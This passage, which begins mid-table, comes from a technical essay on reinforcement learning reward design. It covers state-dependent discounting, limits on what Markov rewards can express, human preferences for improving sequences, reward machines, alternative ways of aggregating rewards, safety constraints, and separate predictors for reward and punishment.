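| Stay on the middle path for one step, then jump down | 70 |

No fixed γ below 1 fits these numbers, though they seem reasonable. One step on the high path followed by a route worth 70 has a utility of 60, so the reward for that step must be $60 - 70\gamma$. The reward for a step on the middle path must likewise be $70 - 80\gamma$, which is larger by $10(1-\gamma)$. Staying on the middle path forever would therefore be better than staying on the high path forever, but the utilities given are 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path. At γ = 0.9, for example, each step earns −2 on the middle path and −3 on the high path, so staying forever is worth −20 and −30 respectively.

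A discount that depends on the state and action solves the problem. Suppose a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Staying for one step and then jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 make the same two plans worth the required 70 and 0.

Pitis derived this form from seven axioms. Four are versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to pairs of a starting state and a policy. The fifth requires indifference between policies that differ only in what they would do in situations that never occur. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans the same way before and after it takes an action. The seventh requires the distant future to matter less and less in the long run. He also assumes that preferences don't depend on the history, so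 his result could apply to the investor only if the state included her balance.

The resulting discount can exceed 1 at some steps. Suppose the high path is slippery, so that half the time an agent that tries to stay there slides down to the middle path, from which the best route is worth 80. If the reward for trying to stay is 25 and the discount is 1.2, the utility $X$ of always trying to stay is

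$$X = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5X + 0.5 \times 80) = 182.5$$

The utility is finite because each step multiplies future utility by 1.2 but has only a one-half chance of keeping the agent on the high path. Staying on the high path forever would give infinite utility, but the probability of doing so is zero.

Pitis contrasts this with two earlier derivations in economics, which keep the discount at or below 1 by requiring every imaginable trajectory to have a bounded utility. He objects that a rational agent doesn't need preferences over trajectories that can't happen. A chess program, for example, doesn't have to assign a utility to opening with the same pawn move three times in a row.

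A fixed discount is less of a problem than the cliff example suggests, because with the right reward it can misorder only suboptimal policies. Pitis proved that for every γ below 1, some Markov reward keeps the best policy optimal and gives it the correct values. With the rewards for γ = 0.9, the best plan from the high path is still to jump down twice at once, and its value is still 70.

This matters when a learner hasn't yet found the best policy, as is common in long tasks. If it has discovered the first jump but not the second, the rewards for γ = 0.9 give the middle path a value of about −20 and the high path about −30. The learner therefore jumps to the middle path and stays there, for a true utility of −2 instead of 50. The designer also needs to know the best policy's utility in every state to calculate the rewards for a fixed γ, which limits the guarantee's practical use.

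### Which tasks can a Markov reward express?

The axioms apply to preferences over all possible histories. A designer usually has one environment and a less detailed request, such as a list of acceptable behaviours. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three kinds of request: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared.

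They considered environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that always choose the same action in the same state. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value at the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. They proved that each kind of request includes requests that no Markov reward can express.

In their first counterexample, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The designer accepts one and rejects the other, but both always produce the same rewards. This is a weak objection to rewards, since few people care what a learner would do in a state it can't reach. Bowling and colleagues exclude such requests by assuming that people judge policies by the histories they produce, and Pitis's fifth axiom excludes them too.

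In the second, more serious counterexample, the agent has two actions in each of two states, and the designer wants it to choose a different action in each. Suppose the agent visits both states equally often whatever it does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ those in the second. The acceptable policies earn $x_1 + y_2$ and $x_2 + y_1$, while the unacceptable ones earn $x_1 + y_1$ and $x_2 + y_2$. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

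Requests for consistency have the same problem. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. In the investment project, a designer might want the learner to give the lamp the same colour at every payment. A Markov reward could make red the best colour, but it can't make all-red and all-blue equally good and every mixture worse unless the state records an earlier colour. Such requests violate the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, because the better choice at one step depends on the choice at another.

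Abel and Ho restate the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. The original proof shows this only for some environments, and the stronger version is false. In an environment with a single state, for example, the designer can express any set by giving a reward of 1 to the acceptable actions and 0 to the rest.

Before training, a designer can check whether any Markov reward can express a particular request. When the request is a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues' algorithm first lists every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. It then calculates how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these visits, so the request becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities. The algorithm searches for rewards that give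 the acceptable policies equal values and put them ahead of the others by the largest possible margin. If that margin is above zero, it returns the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward can express the request.

This takes polynomial time, so it remains practical as the problem grows, and similar algorithms work for the two kinds of ranking. But the algorithms require the environment's transition probabilities. Rewards must also be allowed to take any real value, because the problem becomes NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in every case) if only a few values are allowed. Abel and colleagues also proved that a request can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

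One experiment estimated how common inexpressible requests are by generating 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets. The share it could express was higher under a looser definition, in which acceptable policies can have different values as long as each beats every unacceptable one. The share fell when the acceptable policies were less alike. The counterexamples therefore aren't rare, but designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so these shares don't measure how often a practical request would fail.

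Abel and colleagues also trained a Q-learning agent on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The designer accepted two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. With rewards from the algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of them. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its final policy was close to the acceptable ones but didn't always match them. These plausible-looking rewards favoured slightly different behaviour from what the designer wanted.

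### What people prefer

The investor's wishes matter more because real people share them. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), participants went through two painful trials. In the short one, they held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so for most of them.

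When the participants later had to choose which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the long one. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more, so its summed pain is greater under any positive discount factor. However, the average of its worst and last moments is less painful, as with the sequence (−8, −8, −5). The researchers concluded that duration plays only a small role when people look back on an unpleasant experience.

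Other studies also find that people prefer sequences that improve. In 1991, George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman found that 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose gradually from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. In *Negative Time Preference*, Loewenstein and Prelec report that most people consider a declining series close to the worst possible order, whatever events it contains.

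Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, tested two common assumptions about choices over time, that people want good outcomes sooner and that the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its parts (separability). Both failed when people chose between explicit sequences, although people may still discount a single outcome in the usual way. The same person can want a single good dinner soon but want the best dinner of a series to come last, and no fixed γ would produce both preferences.

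In their review of the economists' discounted utility model, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) identify an assumption behind these failures, that one discount rate can represent all of a person's reasons for caring about time. A wish for improvement favors having better outcomes later, while impatience favors having them sooner, so a single rate can at best be a compromise between the two.

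### Are these preferences mistakes?

Bowling and colleagues respond to such findings by distinguishing a person's goals from her behaviour in pursuing them. People who choose inconsistently may be pursuing an ordinary goal badly, and an additive reward might still represent that goal. Pitis notes the conclusion in the review by Frederick and colleagues that the discounted utility model "has little empirical support". He similarly argues that this doesn't invalidate discounting, because people regularly violate the standards of rational choice.

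The reply is plausible for some of the salary choices. If both salaries change by $1,000 a year, each totals $125,000. Someone with the falling salary could save the extra money from the first two years and spend it in the last two. At 5% interest, she could spend as much each year as with the rising salary and have about $1,080 left over. A person who changes her mind after seeing this calculation had probably made a mistake. But someone else might still prefer the rising salary because she doesn't trust herself to save or would find yearly pay cuts discouraging.

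The cold-water choices are harder to interpret because the participants relied on their memories. Some may have forgotten how long each trial lasted, and would have chosen the short one if they had seen the two written side by side. Others may have understood that the long trial contained more pain and still wanted its better ending. The reply applies only to the first group.

It is weakest for the investor, whose preferences are consistent. She ranks lotteries by expected utility, so she satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms whichever of the three utilities she uses. Unlike a hyperbolic discounter, she also doesn't change her mind as time passes. Before she pays the fee of 10, she plans to take the 5 afterwards instead of starting the project, and she then does so. Her preferences violate only the fifth axiom.

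Separability over time is easy to confuse with the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, because Loewenstein and Prelec also call separability "independence". The axiom is about outcomes that exclude each other, as when a coin toss gives a person either A or C, while separability is about events that all happen, one after another. It is reasonable to ignore what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. It is much less obvious that someone should ignore what happened yesterday when she judges today. Evidence that people violate separability therefore isn't, by itself, evidence that they are irrational.

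A defender of additive rewards can answer that the designer has left something out of the reward. If people enjoy improvement, a step from 2 to 3 brings a feeling of progress as well as the 3, and the reward for that step should include both. The sum then ranks the sequences correctly. But the feeling depends on the earlier 2, so the state has to include it. If the designer can add whatever the reward needs to the state, any preference that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can be represented by an additive reward, and no consistent preference could count as evidence against the reward hypothesis. If the state is fixed in advance, the −15 limit is enough to refute the hypothesis.

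## What can be used when one additive reward is not enough?

A Markov reward can't express the investor's −15 limit unless the state includes her running total. The smallest fix is to add the total to the state and keep everything else the same.

### Adding history to the state

She can receive 5 now or start the small project, with its ten payments of 1 and final reward of 25. The designer can include her running total in the state, keep the ordinary rewards, and subtract an extra 1,000 on the first step that takes the total below −15. The state must also record whether she has already broken the limit, so that the penalty can't apply twice. From a total of 0, the project is worth +15, so she should start it. From −10, her total after the fee, the sixth payment takes the total to −16 and the project is worth −985, so she should take the 5. The rewards still add up, so ordinary learning methods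 work without change.

Her other two wishes require adding different information to the state. If she wants rewards to improve, the state has to include the previous reward. If she judges a sequence by its worst and last rewards, the state has to include the worst reward so far and the latest one.

The drawback is the number of states. If the 21-step project can start from any whole-number total between −15 and 50, each stage needs 66 versions, plus one for a broken limit. That makes 1,407 states instead of 21. A learner with a separate estimate for each state could have learned the best action at a total of 10 but nothing about a total of 11.

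### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing only the parts of the history that affect the reward. A reward machine has a finite number of states and moves between them when certain events occur. Its current state determines which reward function applies.

In one example of a reward machine, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves to a second state when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the office gives a reward of 0 before the pickup and 1 after it. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The reward isn't Markov if the learner sees only the robot's position, but it is if the learner also sees the machine's state.

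A reward machine can also express a preference for keeping the same lamp colour throughout the investment project. It needs four states: no colour yet, only red so far, only blue so far, and mixed. The designer subtracts a penalty when the machine enters the mixed state, so all-red and all-blue are equally good and every mixture is worse.

However, a finite machine can't keep track of the investor's total in an endless task where that total could grow indefinitely. The original project's −15 limit needs only 17 machine states, one for each total from 0 to −15 and one for a broken limit.

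The learner can use the machine to learn more from each experience. Suppose a payment takes the total from −3 to −4. The learner can work out that the same payment at −15 would have brought a reward of −1,001, and update its estimate for that case too. It therefore learns about the penalty without breaking the limit. This works because the total affects only the reward, not what happens next in the project. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to the best policy, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

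Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each change of machine state. This can speed up learning, but the policy for fetching coffee always heads for the nearest coffee station, even if a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

### Carrying past rewards as a stock

Some goals depend on how much the return varies as well as on its average. Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which the learner first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the designer wants a high average return minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The learner does better by taking the first reward into account and choosing the opposite, which always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1.

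Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, add past rewards to the state as a "stock", a method they take from earlier work by Pires and colleagues. If $d_t$ is the weight of a reward after $t$ steps, the stock changes as follows:

$$C_{t+1} = \frac{d_t}{d_{t+1}}\,(C_t + R_{t+1})$$

Without discounting, this is just the running total. With γ = 0.9, two payments of 1 give a stock of −1.11 and then −2.35. The division restates past rewards in terms of the current step, because a reward now counts for less than the same reward did at the start. At any time, the stock and the return still to come satisfy

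$$C_0 + G_0 = d_t\,(C_t + G_t)$$

so the learner can judge the whole trajectory from its current state.

Variance needs one more step because it depends on all possible returns, so it can't be calculated from a single one. For a fixed target $c$, the designer can score each total return $G$ as $G - 3(G-c)^2$ and maximise the average score. Trying many targets and keeping the best result gives the same answer as maximising the average return minus three times the variance. The method of Moghimi and colleagues sets the target through the starting stock, so one learner can solve the task for all targets at once.

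The method also works with non-exponential discounts if the state includes the time. The hyperbolic learner that kept postponing the investment project restarted its clock at every decision. If the clock keeps running and $k = 0.1$, the best plan at the outset is to start the project after about 32 steps, and the learner follows that plan.

Moghimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The learner that kept its original clock did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It also did considerably better than a version that received the time as an input but still restarted its clock, so the gain didn't come only from the extra information. The comparison used 40 million frames per run instead of the usual 200 million, and it doesn't show that hyperbolic discounting is better than a fixed γ.

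Discounting and risk aversion can also interact. In a small grid with gambles at different distances, a risk-neutral agent chose a nearer target under hyperbolic discounting than under exponential discounting, while risk-averse agents chose more distant ones. Hyperbolic weights decline slowly at longer delays, which makes a safe, distant reward relatively more valuable.

Even with the stock, the designer has to add the penalty for crossing the investor's limit of −15, because the final score depends only on the total.

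### Replacing the sum

A designer can also leave the rewards and the state alone and change how the learner combines the rewards. The Bellman equation works because a sum can be computed backwards, one reward at a time. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, extend it to other summaries with this property, such as the discounted maximum:

$$\max\nolimits_\gamma(r_1, r_2, \ldots) = \max\bigl(r_1,\ \gamma \max\nolimits_\gamma(r_2, \ldots)\bigr)$$

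To compute some summaries, the learner has to pass back several numbers. A mean, for example, requires both the sum and the number of rewards. The table shows how four summaries would score the two running examples without discounting. Quitting or declining at the start scores 0 in every case.

| Summary | Numbers passed back | Finishing the investment | Accepting the mirror task |
|---|---|---|---|
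| Sum | 1 | +10 | −10 |
| Maximum | 1 | +30 | +1 |
| Minimum | 1 | −1 | −30 |
| Mean | 2 | +0.48 | −0.48 |

With the maximum, only the largest reward counts, so the learner accepts both projects. It would finish the investment even for a final reward of 2. With the minimum, it refuses both, and would refuse the investment even if the final reward were a million.

The lowest running total, $L$, can be computed backwards too:

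$$L(r_1, r_2, \ldots) = r_1 + \min\bigl(0,\ L(r_2, \ldots)\bigr)$$

with $L = 0$ for an empty sequence. By passing back both the sum and $L$, the learner can check whether a given policy respects the −15 limit.

Finding the best policy is harder. Dynamic programming keeps the best continuation from each state and discards the others, which works only if earlier rewards never reverse the ranking of two continuations. The sum, minimum and maximum meet this condition, but the mean does not. A single reward of 10 has a higher mean than three rewards of 6, but after a reward of −10 the means are 0 and 2, so the three smaller rewards are better. The −15 limit also fails the condition, because the fee reverses the investor's choice. In both cases, the learner's state must also include information about the past.

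Convergence needs a further condition. Tang and colleagues prove that the equation for a fixed policy has a unique solution if each update is a contraction, as it is for a sum with γ below 1. The discounted maximum also meets this condition, but the undiscounted one doesn't. For example, if a state always leads back to itself with a reward of 0, the undiscounted equation is $V = \max(0, V)$, so a mistaken estimate of 50 would never change.

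Randomness also makes it harder to maximise the best reward. If two steps each independently give 0 or 10 with equal probability, the larger of the two expected rewards is 5, but the expected value of the larger reward is 7.5. Tang and colleagues note that an early method for maximising the best reward treated these two quantities as the same. A learner can avoid this mistake by estimating the distribution of possible results instead of only their averages, but Tang and colleagues leave a full study of random tasks to future work.

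In their experiments, the agent's behaviour depended heavily on how its rewards were summarised. In a simulated moon landing, a lander trained to maximise its best single reward thrust aggressively and was more likely to land hard, while one trained to maximise its worst reward was cautious. When they subtracted the variance from the sum, the lander stayed in the air until the episode ended, because good and bad landings both brought large rewards, which increased the variance.

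They also trained a learner to choose investments with a high Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to its variability. Its ratio averaged 1.12 in the test period, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. The averages cover only five training runs, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.79 to 1.22, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

### Limiting expected harm

In a constrained decision process, a safety score measures harm separately from the reward. The learner maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected safety score above a fixed threshold.

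Bowling and colleagues use a task with two actions, L and R, to show how this can violate the axioms of rational choice. The learner acts twice, so RL means R followed by L. The following payoffs illustrate the argument, with a requirement that the expected safety score be at least 0 (LR isn't needed):

| Actions | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −1 |
| RL | 4 | +1 |
| RR | 2 | +1 |

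A coin toss between RL and RR is better than LL, because LL breaks the constraint. This preference reverses if each option is mixed with an even chance of getting RR instead. The coin toss mixture has an average reward of 2.5 and remains safe. The LL mixture is now better, because it has an average reward of 6 and its average safety score of 0 meets the constraint. Mixing the same alternative into both options should not change which is preferred, so the reversal violates independence.

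The same payoffs violate continuity. RL is better than RR, and RR is better than LL, so continuity requires some gamble between RL and LL to be exactly as good as RR, but none is. If the chance of LL is above one half, the gamble breaks the constraint and is worse than RR. If the chance is one half or below, the gamble's average reward is at least 4, which is better than the 2 from RR.

A designer can't always replace the constraint with a fixed penalty for harm. The best policy that meets the constraint here chooses LL and RL half the time each, for an average reward of 7. If a point of safety is worth less than 3 points of reward, LL is best, and above 3, RL is best. At exactly 3, they tie, so the learner might still choose LL every time and break the constraint.

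Whether violating independence is a mistake depends on what the designer wants to control. A taxi company might reasonably limit the average accident rate across its fleet. But safe journeys can offset dangerous ones in an average, so limiting the average is a poor substitute for a limit that has to hold on every journey.

### Harm as a yes-or-no signal

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) replaces numerical rewards with a yes-or-no aversive signal. The learner's only goal is to reach a point after which it always avoids that signal.

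Ameloot illustrates the advantage of his method, A-learning, with a choice between two actions. One always gives +1, while the other gives +5 for a long stretch, then −10 for an equally long stretch, and keeps alternating. With a fixed learning rate, Q-learning keeps changing its estimate of the second action to match the current stretch. A-learning permanently rules out the second action after its first aversive signal.

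A-learning also rules out any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions left. In the mirror task, it would rule out one earlier step per run and reach the decision to accept after 21 runs, compared with about 220 for the TD learner. But if ordinary costs counted as aversive signals, it would also rule out the first payment of the investment project, so the designer has to decide in advance which negative outcomes are unacceptable harms and which are only costs.

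Permanent decisions can also make the learner too cautious. If every action carries a small risk of harm, the learner will eventually rule them all out. Ameloot proves that A-learning never discards a policy that reliably avoids harm, but such a policy may not exist. A-learning resembles a method Matthias Heger proposed in 1994, which judges each action by the worst outcome it has ever led to.

### Is one number enough?

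*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argued that maximising a single numerical reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that an intelligent agent should receive a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective.

Silver and his co-authors say that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that some good compromises are not the best choice under any fixed weights. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If the weights add to 1, at least one of the first two policies always has a weighted total of 5 or more, while the third always has a total of 4. Someone who wants to maximize the lower of the two scores would still choose the third.

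This is a good argument against fixed weights, but not against single rewards in general. The designer can include both running totals in the state and give the smaller one as the reward at the end. The learner then receives one number and chooses the compromise between the two totals.

A strict order of priorities is harder to represent with a single reward. If any improvement in safety matters more than any improvement in speed, no finite penalty works in every case. A penalty of 1,000 outweighs a gain of 100 if the harm is certain, but not if its probability is below 10%. Such priorities violate continuity, so a defender of single rewards can reply that they are unreasonable. Most people accept small risks to travel faster, so this is a fair reply for many ordinary goals.

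Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a learner using vectors, with separate estimates for speed and safety, can adapt almost immediately when the importance of either changes. A learner that has estimated only their weighted sum can't recover the two parts and may have to learn again.

Both sides claim to have the more general approach. Silver and his co-authors treat problems with several objectives as special cases of maximizing a single reward, while Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is a vector with one entry. However, a vector doesn't determine whether to choose a safer policy or a faster one, so someone still has to supply a rule for choosing. Any rule that satisfies the axioms of rational choice can be expressed as a single reward with an enlarged state.

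In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question whether a rule for combining goals into one reward always exists. Happiness and justice, for example, may have no common measure, and the same could be true of a walk on the beach and breakfast. A person who can't compare two such options violates completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked or judged equal. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers consider other ways to describe goals as well as rewards. A vector of rewards can leave the comparison open during training, but someone will have to make a choice before the system acts.

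Different objectives may also need different discounts. Vamplew and colleagues argue that pain and hunger can't share one reward signal because pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Suppose an animal discounts pain at γ = 0.5 and food at γ = 0.99, and must choose between avoiding a pain of 10 and getting food worth 5. If the choice is immediate, it avoids the pain. If the choice is ten steps away, the pain counts as 0.01 and the food as 4.5, so the animal plans to accept the pain for the food, but reverses that decision when the time comes.

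As with hyperbolic discounting, keeping the original clock by adding the time to the state would remove the inconsistency. But the animal would then give almost no weight to any pain after the first ten steps, which isn't a sensible way to represent pain, so this fix isn't always satisfactory. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Silviu Pitis and others that some problems with several objectives can't be reduced to one scalar objective.

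### Predicting reward and punishment separately

A learner can predict good and bad outcomes separately even if it combines the predictions before acting. Connor and Trappenberg (2013) give a reason to do this in *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation*. Suppose food follows a light unless a tone accompanies the light. A simple linear predictor learns +1 for the light and −1 for the tone, so the two cancel. When it receives the tone alone, it predicts a punishment, although the tone only meant that no food was coming.

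Their solution uses one predictor for reward and another for punishment. Neither prediction can be negative, and the learner subtracts predicted punishment from predicted reward to get a single value. The tone can now cancel the expected food without lowering the reward prediction below zero. The punishment prediction is also zero, because the learner has never received a punishment.

A simulation tested the two-predictor design with 50 training examples, each containing signals for reward and punishment and signals that cancelled them. When few examples had a cancelling signal stronger than the outcome signal it cancelled, the separate predictors made much smaller errors on such cases than standard predictors did. Standard predictors improved with more of these examples but generally remained less accurate. The test favoured the two-predictor design, though, because the simulation followed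 the same formula as the design and involved no actions or delays.

An agent can predict reward and punishment separately and still have a single objective. Under the always-pay policy, the investment project has a predicted reward of 30 and a predicted punishment of 20, and the difference is the usual value of +10. If each prediction has its own TD estimate for every state, with the same learning rate and a starting value of zero, their difference always equals the estimate of a single TD learner. Splitting the prediction therefore doesn't speed up learning about the late payoff.

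The objective changes if each predictor assumes its own best future action. *Unified Models of Human Behavioral Agents in Bandits, Contextual Bandits and RL* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2020) uses one such method, split Q-learning. It keeps one table for positive rewards and one for negative rewards, updates each towards its own highest next estimate, and adds the two tables' estimates to choose an action.

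Suppose the final reward of the investment project is 15 instead of 30, so finishing loses 5. In the reward table, the first payment has a value of 15, which is the reward if the learner finishes. In the punishment table, it has a value of −1, which is the punishment if the learner quits immediately afterwards. The sum is +14, so the learner pays. The same happens at every later step, and the learner finishes a project that it should have refused. To prevent this, the values in both tables need to be based on the same next action.

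Lin and colleagues report mixed results that don't show a reliable advantage for either standard split Q-learning or MaxPain, a related split method. In 100 randomly generated decision tasks, standard split Q-learning won an average of 40.5% of its comparisons with other methods, while ordinary Q-learning won 55.1% and MaxPain won 55.7%. In a simpler set of tasks with two choices, MaxPain won 35.9% and ordinary Q-learning won 38.6%.

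Separate tables also let the designer weight rewards and punishments differently. One version, a rough model of chronic pain, halved the weight of new positive rewards and forgot old ones faster. In the game PacMan, this agent stayed in a corner far from the ghosts and ignored nearby dots, even though it lost 1 point with every step. Lin and colleagues warn that such models don't capture all aspects of the disorders they are named after, but the example shows that changing the balance between the two tables can make an agent stop seeking rewards.

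Separate discounts for rewards and punishments can instead give late harms more weight. If the punishment predictor uses γ = 0.999 while rewards keep their shorter horizon, the harm of −1,000 after 500 steps counts as −606, compared with −6.6 at γ = 0.99. This is a new objective, and it carries the same risk of changing plans as in the example of pain and food.

### Evidence from animals and people

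Animals seem to treat a missing reward differently from a punishment. Connor and Trappenberg point to experiments on extinction, in which an animal unlearns what a signal means. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food usually unlearns this after seeing the light repeatedly without food. A tone that meant "no food" doesn't lose its effect so easily when researchers play it alone. If the tone were simply a prediction of punishment, the same procedure should work for both signals.

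According to Lin and colleagues, people with Parkinson's disease are typically better at learning to avoid bad outcomes than at learning to obtain good ones. This is consistent with separate systems for reward and punishment, but a single system that learns at different rates from good and bad surprises could also explain it.

The biological evidence is clearer for separate inputs than for separate values. Vamplew and colleagues note that taste, internal sensations and the concentration of the blood all affect how much an animal values salt at any moment, so several signals can contribute to one decision. A better test for separate value systems would compare the brain's responses to a signal for "no food" and a signal for pain, after matching how much each signal reduces the animal's willingness to act. A system that represented only a single value should respond to both the same way.
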